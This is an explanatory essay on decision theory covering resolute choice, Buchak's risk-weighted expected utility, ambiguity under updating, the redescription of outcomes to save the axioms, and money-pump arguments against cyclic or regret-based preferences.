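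The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different way to stay with B, which he called resolute choice. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates it with an example of Hammond's. A person most wants to try an addictive drug and then stop, and would rather never take it than become an addict. But once they have tried it, they will prefer to continue. A person who ignores this starts and becomes an addict, while one who uses backward induction never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, even though they now prefer to continue.

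Machina's agent and McClennen's both leave the switch at B, but for different reasons. At 12:05 Machina's agent prefers B because of the risk it has run. McClennen's agent would prefer A if the choice stood alone, but stays with B because it resolved to. If someone woke both agents at 12:05 and told them about a first roll they hadn't known about, Machina's could still choose B, but McClennen's would have no resolution to carry out.

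McClennen described resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present self and future selves. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, turns this into a procedure. The agent lists some plans that no other plan dominates. Starting with the last and working back, each future self vetoes any plan that falls short of the best it could still do by more than a fixed amount. The first self then chooses among the plans that remain. If none remain, the selves have failed to agree. Jaffray thinks the selves have a better chance of cooperating than players in a game, since parts of one mind can't bluff each other.

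Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops being plausible once its defenders explain how it works. In his view, an agent that acts against its present preference is following a plan it no longer has a reason to follow.

Adopting a plan might instead change the agent's preferences or make it unable to do anything else. Gustafsson doubts that planning removes abilities, since someone who has made a plan can evidently still break it. He also argues that planning with either effect is an extra option, which the original decision problem did not include. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and a decision tree that includes only sailing untied leaves out one of his options. If we add the extra option, we can also attach a penalty to it. When the penalty is large enough, the agent should turn the option down, and it then faces the original money pump. This argument relies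 on Gustafsson's assumption that preferences are irrational if they force a mistake in even one possible situation. An agent that can bind itself in practice with little penalty has little reason to worry about a case where the penalty is large.

Some defenders give the agent a second-order preference for being steadfast, which outweighs its ordinary preference for A. Gustafsson answers that the axioms apply to overall preferences, which already include everything the agent cares about, so a second-order preference adds nothing. Under a milder proposal, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to break it. This doesn't help the Allais chooser, who does prefer to break it, but it could help an agent with gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson thinks such an agent can change course without being irrational. It may have rejected an option at the start only because something better was available,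 which may no longer be the case.

None of these objections applies to Machina's agent. At 12:05 it prefers B, has not changed its ranking of lotteries, and is free to move the switch. To show that this agent is irrational, Gustafsson has to argue that a past risk is not worth caring about.

### Buchak's theory and the dominated strategy

Lara Buchak's theory tells an agent how to value a lottery but leaves open how it should choose over time. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, calls the quantity to maximize *risk-weighted expected utility*. As Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains, the weight of a result depends on its own probability and on the probability of doing strictly better. If the results from worst to best are x₁, …, xₙ, the value of a gamble is

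u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of getting at least xⱼ) · (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from *j* = 2 to *n*. The agent starts with the worst result, which it is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the function r. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are uncertain.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs calls this cautious agent Rhoda. Suppose Rhoda faces Savage's gambles and assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 0.5 to $500,000 and 1 to $2,500,000. The sure $500,000 of Gamble 1 is worth 0.5 to her, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5, or about 0.495. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² = 0.01. So she makes the Allais choices, Gambles 1 and 4, while an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose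 Gambles 2 and 4.

Suppose Rhoda can learn whether the ticket is one of the first eleven before she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2. If it is, Gamble 2 offers a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, which she values at (10/11)² ≈ 0.83, against 0.5 for the sure $500,000 from Gamble 1. If it is not, both gambles pay $500,000. So she prefers Gamble 1 before she learns anything, but afterwards she will either prefer Gamble 2 or be indifferent.

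Briggs built an objection on a problem of this kind. Suppose someone offers Rhoda $100 to accept the information. By backward induction, she sees that if she accepts, she will end up with Gamble 2 plus $100, which is still worth less to her than Gamble 1, so she refuses the money and takes Gamble 1. But she could have accepted the $100, heard the news and chosen Gamble 1 anyway. She would then have been $100 richer whichever ticket came up, so her strategy is dominated.

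Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when another available strategy dominates it, but she denies that the better strategy is available to Rhoda. At the start, Rhoda can choose whether to hear the news, but she cannot choose what she will do afterwards. Briggs replies that Rhoda can perform each step of the better strategy when its time comes, and that this is enough to make the strategy available.

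Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. Someone who uses backward induction treats their later choices as fixed facts, like another person's choices. Buchak therefore compares the earlier and later Rhodas to two players in a game. The result is worse for both than another they could have reached together, but each has done the best she can given what the other will do, and on the usual view neither is irrational. If Rhoda is instead one agent acting over time, she should choose a whole strategy and carry it out resolutely. She then takes the $100 and keeps Gamble 1. Buchak does not decide between these views, though she says resolute choice may be better if a person's stages have a unity that separate people lack.

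Both defences have a drawback. Even if each stage of Rhoda is rational on its own, she ends up $100 poorer than she could have been. If she is resolute, and the ticket is one of the first eleven, she must turn down a gamble worth 0.83 to her for a prize worth 0.5. Under Jaffray's procedure, a later self would veto the plan unless it was willing to make a sacrifice that large. Machina's rule avoids both problems, because Rhoda would put the other 89 tickets back into the calculation and still prefer Gamble 1.

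### When nothing has been lost

Machina's argument allows an agent to have almost any preferences over lotteries, and Gul and Lantto looked for a limit. They accept that people may be disappointed or elated by how a risk turned out, but think these feelings make sense only if the risk changed what people can get. If everything on offer at a later choice was also available at the start, and the lottery the agent liked best then is still on offer, the agent has neither lost nor gained anything. In that case, their condition, *weak consequentialism*, requires that choosing that lottery at the later point be part of an optimal plan.

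The condition does not determine what an agent in Yudkowsky's game should do at 12:05, because a guaranteed $24,000 was not available before noon. But it rules out the mother's behaviour. After the coin picks Abbie, the mother can give the treat to Abbie, give it to Ben or toss again. All three options were available before the first toss, and she liked a fair toss best, so under the condition she should be willing to toss again. Gul and Lantto concede that her example is an argument against their condition, but they attribute her behaviour to fairness in allocating an indivisible good, which they think may matter less to a theory of choice under uncertainty.

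They prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to *betweenness*, which says that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. The theorem covers agents whose behaviour in decision trees fits a single continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better chances. Betweenness is also equivalent to being able to plan for each contingency separately. In their example, a commuter finds driving if it rains and biking if it is sunny as good as taking the bus if it rains and walking if it is sunny. If the commuter can plan for rain and sun separately, driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must be just as good.

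Buchak's theory does not satisfy betweenness. Rhoda values an even chance of utility 1 or 0 at 0.5² = 0.25, the same as a sure utility of 0.25. If a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, she values the combined lottery at only 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. She therefore ranks the mixture below both options, whereas the mother ranks her mixture above both of its options.

Epstein's *Behavior under risk* describes two theories that do satisfy betweenness, weighted utility and disappointment aversion. Disappointment aversion gives extra weight to disappointing results, which are those worse than the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. If these results count double, a lottery's value *v* is its expected utility minus the average shortfall of its results below *v*, where results above *v* have a shortfall of zero. If $24,000 has a utility of 0.96 and $27,000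 a utility of 1, the Allais problems come out as follows.

| | Expected utility | Value with disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 1B | 0.971 | 0.943 |
| 2A | 0.326 | 0.1966 |
| 2B | 0.330 | 0.1976 |

This agent makes the Allais choices, but in a decision tree it behaves much like an expected utility maximizer. Gul and Lantto show that an agent with betweenness preferences maximizes expected utility within each tree, using a utility function that depends on the whole tree. In Yudkowsky's game, the best prospect is worth 0.1976, so getting nothing has a utility of about −0.198 throughout the tree. At 12:05, setting B is worth 0.965 and A is worth 0.96, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the choice between 1A and 1B were the whole problem, getting nothing would have a utility of −0.96, B would be worth 0.942, and the agent would choose A.

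### The Ellsberg urn in two stages

The Ellsberg choices also cause problems over time. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and announces that the ball is not yellow. If *n* balls in the urn are black, the chance that the drawn ball is black is now *n*/(30 + *n*). Bradley and Stefánsson compare the chances of winning before and after such an announcement.

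| Bet | Before the news | If the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |

An agent that follows the *maxmin* model of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler judges each bet by its worst case, which here is the lowest possible chance of winning. At first it prefers a bet on black or yellow, with a worst case of 2/3, to a bet on red or yellow, with a worst case of 1/3. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst cases become 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it wants to switch to red.

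An agent that foresees this will want to avoid the news. Suppose it has a $100 bet on black or yellow and values money in proportion to the amount. Without the announcement, the bet is worth about $67 to it. If it will hear the announcement and be free to switch, it expects to end up with what is in effect a bet on red or yellow, worth about $33. It would therefore pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing the announcement.

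*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) compares several remedies. In one, proposed by the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, the agent's plan affects how it updates its beliefs. In this example, an agent that had planned to bet on black or yellow could disregard every urn with fewer than 20 black balls after hearing the news. The worst case for black would then be 20/50, which is better than the 1/3 for red, so the agent would keep its bet. An agent that had planned to bet on red could go on considering every possible urn. Two agents with the same initial beliefs could therefore reach different beliefs after the same news because they had made different plans. Like Machina, Hanany and Klibanoff give up tree separability.

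Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the beliefs an agent may start with. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, explain that the agent's set of probabilities must be *rectangular*, meaning that it includes every combination of the probabilities the agent allows for the news and for what follows. In the urn, the probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability that it is red if it is not yellow. A rectangular set therefore allows an overall probability of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The worst-case probability of black or yellow drops to 0, while that of red or yellow is still 1/3. The agent therefore bets on red or yellow from the start and never changes its mind, but it no longer has the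 Ellsberg preferences.

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, justifies this kind of restriction by arguing that consistency matters only for contingencies that the agent itself foresees and plans for, not for any that a theorist might choose. On this view, an agent that doesn't expect to hear about yellow balls doesn't need to adjust its beliefs to such news. However, *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) shows by example that the restriction cannot restore consistency in every game, even if the players forget nothing.

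One can also accept the reversal. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) analyses agents that predict their later choices and plan around them. The economist Paolo Ghirardato and colleagues, quoted in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), defend the reversal itself. Red may seem the less ambiguous bet after the news, and they think a rule that forbids an agent from choosing it is too strict. In their view, choices should be consistent over time only where ambiguity plays no part.

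The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein took these difficulties as evidence against ambiguity aversion. According to Savochkin and colleagues, the two economists saw a real conflict between the whole idea of ambiguity and several natural requirements on choice over time. Siniscalchi replied in 2009 that a theorist can "pick any two out of three ingredients", namely tree separability, dynamic consistency and full generality about attitudes to ambiguity. This shows what each remedy gives up, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein could accept the list and still reject ambiguity aversion.

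Bradley and Stefánsson answer them more directly. The news changes the agent's situation, because a bet on black or yellow had a known chance of winning before the news and has an unknown one afterwards, so someone who cares about known chances has a reason to change bets. In the mother's case they see a lasting benefit in keeping to the plan, but they see none here, and they think resolute choice would mean ignoring relevant information. So they again give up the reduction of compound lotteries, since a bet that the agent can revise after the news is not the same as one it must make in advance. They also think it begs the question to call an agent irrational merely because it avoids information. This is persuasive for a parent who would rather not know how the coin landed until the children have agreed on who gets which side, but less so for a bettor who pays $33 to avoid news that she could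 have heard and then ignored.

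## When two outcomes count as different

Most defences of the Allais chooser depend on how finely we may describe an outcome. The Allais choices break no axiom if "nothing" and "nothing after refusing a sure prize" count as different outcomes, but dividing outcomes in this way can make any other pattern of choice consistent with the axioms too.

### How relabelling empties the axioms

John Broome, who proposed adding regret to the outcomes in the Allais case, illustrated the problem with a man called Maurice. In Filipović's retelling (*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, 2024), Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences run in a circle, though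 each one makes sense. The circle disappears if we count staying at home as two outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. Maurice then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home after turning down the mountains last.

This repair doesn't depend on Maurice having good reasons. We can label each option with its alternative for any agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

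| Choice | What the agent takes | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, when the alternative was B | B, when the alternative was A |
| B or C | B, when the alternative was C | C, when the alternative was B |
| C or A | C, when the alternative was A | A, when the alternative was C |

There are now six outcomes, and none appears in more than one row. We can assign a utility of 1 to the three outcomes in the middle column and 0 to the three in the last column. The agent then chooses the outcome with the higher utility in every row, and a ranking by numbers cannot be circular, so the agent's preferences are transitive. The same construction works for any number of options if each outcome's label lists everything on offer, and for an agent that changes its mind from day to day if the label includes the date. So if any difference can make two outcomes count as different, no pattern of choice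 violates transitivity.

Independence has the same problem. If we label each prize with the gamble that produced it, each labelled prize enters the expected utility calculation for only one gamble, as the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) explains. We can then give the gambles any numbers that match the agent's ranking, and choose utilities for each gamble's prizes so that its expected utility equals its number. This works for any probabilities, so the same choices fit someone who thinks a ticket is almost sure to win and someone who thinks it is almost sure to lose. Lara Buchak calls this *belief and desire proliferation*. An observer could no longer use an agent's past choices to work out what it believes or predict what it will do next.

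Decision theorists noticed the danger early. Howard Raiffa complained about the regret defence of the Allais choices that "no longer is zero the same as zero" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

Filipović adds an investor called Herb to show what a good limit would have to exclude. Herb's only aim is a high return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when he could buy Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could buy Renault. Yet buying Fiat when he could buy Renault seems fine to him. His preferences have the same structure as Maurice's, and relabelling makes them transitive in the same way.

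### Felt regret and bare preference

The phrase "nothing after refusing a sure prize" can describe two different complaints. One is that the person will feel unhappy after the draw about having turned down the money. This feeling is an event, like a toothache, that can be mild or severe, and the person may be wrong about how bad it will be. Someone who feared only the feeling would take a pill that reliably prevented regret, and might then choose the gamble.

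The other complaint is about the refusal itself, and it applies even if nobody ever feels anything about it. The pill would not help the dying chooser in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, whose heirs will never hear about the draw.

Few would deny that felt regret makes an outcome different, but anyone who appeals to it has to include it wherever it would occur. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the usual defence includes regret only for someone who gambles and loses. In Allais's own example, someone who takes the sure 100 million francs will learn on ten tickets in a hundred that the gamble would have paid 500 million, and may regret not gambling. When Baccelli and Mongin included the regrets on every ticket, the Allais pattern disappeared, as it does in regret theory when the same ticket determines the result of both lotteries.

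Disappointment works better as an explanation. It comes from comparing a result with what the same gamble could have paid on other tickets. A person who wins nothing falls 139 million francs short of the gamble's average in Allais's first problem, but only 50 million short in the second, so losing hurts more in the first. However, a theory of disappointment violates the sure-thing principle if outcomes are sums of money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither theory can both explain the choices and save the principle. One can save the principle by counting disappointment as part of the outcomes, but then no two gambles in the example share a result for the principle to apply to. Baccelli and Mongin consider this a trivial victory, because they want the axioms to imply the Allais choices, not just permit them. That seems too much to ask of someone who claims only that the choices are not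 irrational.

### Broome's rule

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a version that lets people draw whatever distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent when the difference gives them no reason for a preference. Both versions handle Herb's case. If he cares only about returns, it cannot matter to him whether he bought Fiat shares instead of Volkswagen or instead of Renault, so his preferences really are circular. Maurice's case depends on whether staying at home would in fact be cowardly. If it would, Broome thinks the cowardice makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may treat staying at home in a cowardly way as a separate outcome.

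Felt regret passes this test, because feeling bad makes an outcome worse. But we can't apply the rule to the bare preference until we have decided whether having refused a sure prize can make it worse to end up with nothing. Filipović thinks this circularity affects the rule generally. In his variation on the example, Maurice would stay at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly after turning down the real ones. We have to know whether Maurice can rationally care about this before we can know whether it is a real difference. Filipović also asks why Herb's hatred doesn't count if feeling silly does.

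A difference in feeling can distinguish two outcomes without circularity. If Maurice would feel silly all evening, his evening would be worse. If Herb would be miserable whenever he thought of his Fiat shares, he has an ordinary reason not to buy them, though he then cares about more than returns. The circularity is a problem mainly when there is no such difference in feeling.

The word "rational" in Broome's rule can also mean two things, as Baccelli and Mongin show with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. If a preference is rational as long as it fits with the agent's other preferences, her liking for politeness is enough to make taking the medium slice a different outcome when a large one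 is also on offer. But Herb could then defend himself in the same way, by citing a dislike of having refused a sure prize. If a preference has to be justified, we must ask whether politeness is called for here, which no consistency axiom can settle.

Broome accepts that his rule brings in judgements of this kind. He argues against the moderate Humean, who follows David Hume and holds that reason can criticize a combination of preferences but never a single preference. According to Broome, someone who rejects every rational requirement of indifference must also accept that "rationality allows a person to have any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

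### Gustafsson's rule and the contract that was already lost

Gustafsson proposes a similar rule, the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between having one for sure and having the other for sure. The two rules give different results when two things are so unlike that rationality forbids ranking them at all. Broome's rule treats them as one outcome, since no preference between them is rational, while Gustafsson's counts them as different.

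The rule needs an account of when indifference is required, and Gustafsson gives one for cases where a person pays for something they could have kept for free. The job candidate described earlier prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. He holds the contract for the full professorship, and the dean now offers to end the bargaining for $20. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if he declines that too, the assistant one. The candidate knows he would accept the last offer and would therefore accept the one before it. Declining to pay would leave him with the associate professorship, which he likes less than the full one minus $20, so he pays.

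He could escape if he treated "the full professorship minus $20, when I could have kept it for free" as a separate and much worse outcome. But once he has declined to pay, nobody can charge him for his original contract, so his dislike of paying for it gives him no reason to refuse the associate professorship. Because he can foresee that he won't keep the contract for free whatever he does, Gustafsson applies his earlier point about sunk costs.

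This argument doesn't transfer easily to a single choice between a sure $24,000 and a gamble. The candidate was never going to keep his contract for free, but the Allais chooser can have the $24,000. Nothing is sunk yet when the Allais chooser decides whether to become someone who refused it. Gustafsson could answer that a loss nobody should mind afterwards should not count beforehand either. But that answer depends on the claim that nobody should mind the loss afterwards, which the dying chooser denies.

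Gustafsson's answer to a smaller puzzle shows that the rule allows some comparisons. Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and with two, or between two lumps and three, but you can tell one from three. If cups you can't tell apart are the same outcome, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three. So a comparison with something you are not drinking can distinguish two outcomes. A refused prize is also something you do not have, but he does not let it distinguish outcomes because he thinks it is not worth caring about.

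### Taking the agent's own distinctions as given

Mamou thinks Broome expects decision theory to determine which description of a choice is right, when that is a task for a separate theory of how to represent decisions. Decision theory starts from a description that is assumed to include everything relevant to the agent, so Maurice can't claim that both descriptions of his choice are complete. If he cares about cowardice, the description with three options is incomplete, and if he doesn't, his preferences are circular and irrational. A Humean can therefore leave open which description is right and still hold that preferences must be consistent.

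*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that no behaviour on its own violates expected utility, and compares the principle to hypotheses that scientists can test only together with background assumptions. We often have good evidence about what people want. For example, players at a world chess championship want to win.

The utilities invented earlier for the Allais chooser were 1 for $27,000, 0.96 for $24,000, 0 for nothing and −0.4 for nothing after refusing a sure prize. If these describe everything the person cares about, they should prefer any chance of $27,000 above about 97.1% to a sure $24,000. A 99% chance has an expected utility of 0.986, so if they still take the $24,000, they are inconsistent by their own standards. But they could say that losing a 99% chance is worse than losing a 97% one. Counting that loss as a separate outcome with its own utility removes the inconsistency.

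The philosopher James Dreier suggested checking such claims by asking people about comparisons they could never face as real choices, such as whether Maurice would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if the cowardice could be removed. Someone who had never noticed that their preferences ran in a circle, or who didn't care how the options were paired, would fail the test. An Allais chooser could pass by sincerely ranking "nothing after refusing a sure prize" below "nothing when there was no sure prize".

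The test is imperfect. Mamou describes a woman whose preferences form the same circle as Maurice's, but she chooses home over Rome only because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed home. In her case the outcome to divide is Rome, so Maurice's question would reveal nothing. We have to know which distinctions a person draws before we know what to ask. Filipović objects that Herb could also pass the test if he had suitable opinions about the imaginary comparisons. The test can expose an insincere excuse, but it was not meant to show that a sincere concern is sensible.

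Filipović concludes that any limit must come either from the agent's own concerns, in which case it permits almost anything, or from outside them, in which case it needs a theory of what people have reason to care about. He prefers to give up fine descriptions. An outcome would be something a person could choose and get no matter what the alternatives were, so staying at home would be the same outcome for Maurice in every comparison. Maurice's preferences would then be both circular and rational, and rationality would require transitivity only in some areas of life. On this approach the Allais chooser violates independence, but the violation alone would not show irrationality.

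### Buchak's objection to redescription

Buchak also thinks redescription goes wrong, though she defends the Allais choices. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she compares two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would get as much from the second $50 as from the first but wants to be sure of getting something. The reason of the person buying the ticket is about the outcomes, while the cautious person's is about the gamble as a whole, and a theory that treats every reason as a reason about outcomes misses this difference.

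This rests on Buchak's view that decision theory describes how people choose means to their ends. A gamble is a means and the money is an end, so assigning a utility to the outcome "nothing, from a risky gamble" mixes the two.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* replies that people already value results partly by what produced them, and that this is reasonable. It borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone can save a group of prisoners from a firing squad by killing one of them. That prisoner will die either way, but the person choosing can reasonably think his death is worse if they kill him themselves. The post also avoids the proliferation of beliefs and desires by using a formula to fix the utility of every labelled prize. The formula takes the utility the prize would have if it were certain and multiplies it by a factor determined by the agent's attitude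 to risk.

If we label each prize by its gamble, then for Rhoda, the cautious agent from Buchak's theory, $2,500,000 won in Gamble 2 has a utility of 0.1, while a certain $2,500,000 has a utility of 1. The $500,000 prize in Gamble 2 has a utility of about 0.545, slightly more than the 0.5 of a certain $500,000. The ordinary expected utility of Gamble 2 is then about 0.495, the same value Buchak's theory gives it, and the two values also match for every other gamble. So Rhoda maximizes expected utility over the labelled prizes.

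This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't describe regret. The formula multiplies the utility of nothing by 1.99 when Rhoda loses Gamble 2. If we set the utility of nothing at 1, losing is better than a sure nothing; at −1, it is worse; and at 0, there is no difference. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can't use the formula to tell whether Rhoda minds having gambled and lost.

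Buchak's own theory may not avoid the issue either. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that the theory applies only when outcomes are described in full, and that it then does not easily produce the usual Allais choices. They also find problems with Buchak's two replies to an earlier version of this argument.

### Alice and Bob's bonus

In a 2012 post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein looked for a limit that would still let people care about forgone options. Alice has decided to give Bob, a member of her team, the same large bonus as last year. Then the head of another division asks her to recommend someone for a new project. Bob would love it, but Alice can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him. She now feels she should raise his bonus, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't. An option she rejected has changed which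 of the two bonuses she chooses.

Fallenstein answers that "Alice can care about anything she damn well likes", as long as the outcome includes it. The axioms still constrain her, because outcomes leave out the many things she doesn't care about.

Fallenstein adds the restriction that an agent's preferences should concern features of the world and not which agent is choosing. For example, two AI systems might have the same preferences and beliefs, but one controls the stock markets and the other controls the world's nuclear weapons. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but only one of them could. If each cares whether *it* could have done so, they have a conflict of interest despite their matching preferences. Similarly, Alice may want Bob to get a larger bonus if the company could have moved him and decided not to. If that is really what she wants, she should want the same when another manager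 makes the decision.

That question is useful for Alice, whose concern is fairness to Bob, but less useful for the Allais chooser, who probably doesn't mind if a stranger refuses a sure prize and loses. But people don't usually care whether a stranger gets $24,000 either, and nobody thinks it irrational to want the money for oneself. We can express that wish as a feature of the world by naming who gets the money, and we can likewise name who refused the prize. The restriction therefore permits the bare preference if it allows names, and otherwise rules out ordinary self-interest, along with the reluctance to kill in Williams's example.

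Fallenstein has a better test of what someone cares about. Like Machina's mother with her treat, a parent with one old car to give to one of two children would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The test is whether the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, if either answer seemed equally likely. If not, the parent wants something more than equal chances, and the description of the outcome should include it. We could similarly ask someone who makes the Allais choices whether refusing the sure prize would still matter if they had done it by accident, or had never known that the prize was sure.

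For some aims, it is clear in advance whether two outcomes count as different. Fallenstein considers someone who wants to save as many lives as possible and must choose between rescue plans at 12:01. It is hard to see how the better plan could depend on whether this person also had a chance to decide at 11:59. If they care only about saving lives, "ten people saved" is the same outcome whatever they turned down, so they can't use a forgone option to excuse violating the axioms.

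## Whether an agent that cares about forgone options can be exploited

A regret-averse person can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, even though all three options give the same chances of the same prizes. The job candidate's preferences among contracts are cyclic in the same way. A candidate who looked ahead would accept the dean's first swap but refuse the second, because he could see that it would lead to a third.

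In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a series of offers that also exploits people who look ahead. The trader repeats any offer they refuse. But the argument works only if they trust their own judgment even after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed that requirement with a series now called the Upfront Money Pump, the one in which the dean first offers to end the bargaining for $20.

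### The Upfront Money Pump

The three states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| b | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| c | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| a, after paying $100 | $900 | $1,900 | $2,900 |

The person holds a and knows every offer in advance.

1. They can pay $100 to keep a, which ends the bargaining, or go on.
2. They can swap a for b, which also ends it, or go on.
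3. They choose between c and a.

Suppose the person compares two results at a time by squaring the differences, in thousands of dollars. At the last step they prefer c to a, by 4 to 2, so refusing b at the second step would leave them with c. They prefer b to c by the same margin, so they would take b. The first step is therefore a choice between b and a minus $100. They prefer a minus $100 by 3.61 to 2.42, the same margin as when b paid $100 more, so they pay. They could have kept a for nothing by refusing every offer. The trader could have charged up to about $242.

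Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend the result without assuming that people stay rational after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. The person would then still be rational at the last step and take c, so refusing b would have been a mistake after all. Therefore, if it is rational to refuse to pay, the person will take b. But they like b less than a with the fee paid, so refusing to pay is not rational either.

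In a longer series, if each option is a cent worse than the one offered after it and a one-cent difference does not change the person's preferences, the same reasoning leads them to pay more than $1 million at the first step.

### Counting the whole menu

The pump assumes that a person who expects to end up with b will compare it only with having a and paying for it. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone would choose from three options. Maurice, whose holiday preferences form a cycle, could happily go to Rome when Rome, the mountains and staying at home are all available.

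Regret can work this way too. Suppose the person compares each option with everything on the original menu, including options no longer available, and adds up the results over the three states.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against a less $100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | −2 | – | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| a | – | 2 | −2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| b | −2 | – | 2 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| a less $100 | −0.03 | 1.19 | −2.79 | – | −1.63 |

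This person refuses to pay, refuses b, and takes c at the last step, so they pay nothing and end up with the option they rank highest. No other series announced in advance would make them pay for something they could keep for free, because the menu would include both versions and the free one does better against every rival in every state. The totals don't change along the way, so the person has no reason to abandon their original plan.

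The person does violate tree separability. After they refuse to pay, they can reach only *a*, *b* and *c*, which tie at zero when compared with one another. They prefer *c* at this point only because it does so well against *a* minus $100, an option they have already turned down.

Someone who uses the same scores but drops each option once it is out of reach will sometimes pay when the first person refuses. With a fee of $100, this second person also refuses, since b is worth −1.19 to them and paying is worth −1.63. If the fee is only $50 and b pays $1 more in every state, b scores highest among a, b and c, so the second person expects to take it. On the full menu, b is worth −1.57 and a less $50 is worth −0.82, so they pay. The first person, who keeps counting the whole menu, expects to get c, worth 2.39, and still refuses.

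Gustafsson would say that the first person avoids exploitation only by caring about something that no longer matters. This objection is strong in this example, because the offer to pay $100 for nothing was the worst on the menu, yet it determines whether the person chooses b or c. A trader could steer the person by adding other offers that nobody would accept. For instance, if the extra offer were b less $100, the person would choose a.

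A defender can answer that this comes from adding up the comparisons, which counts a twice, once with the fee and once without. Savage's minimax regret rule avoids this problem. On the full menu, someone who takes a, b or c can miss out on at most $2,000, while someone who pays to keep a can miss out on $2,100. Someone who follows the rule therefore refuses to pay and is indifferent between a, b and c. They must keep counting forgone options, though, because the rule gives the same cycle when it compares options in pairs.

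### Unannounced offers

The protection also depends on knowing in advance which swaps will be offered. Suppose the trader offers one unexpected swap each morning for $100, first c for a, then b for c, then a for b. Someone who treats every morning as a new problem will accept all three and end up with a again, but $300 poorer. Gustafsson would not call this irrational, because the trader knew more than the buyer, but it is still exploitation.

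A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why an agent shouldn't simply remember its earlier choices. Tree separability allows an agent to remember them, but not to let them affect how it values the options still available. Memory helps if the agent drops this restriction. On the second morning the buyer holds c, having paid $100, and can have b for another $100. If they compare only these two options, they prefer b. If their regret also covers the a they gave up the day before, c scores 0 and b scores −2.37, so they keep c and the trader gets only the first $100.

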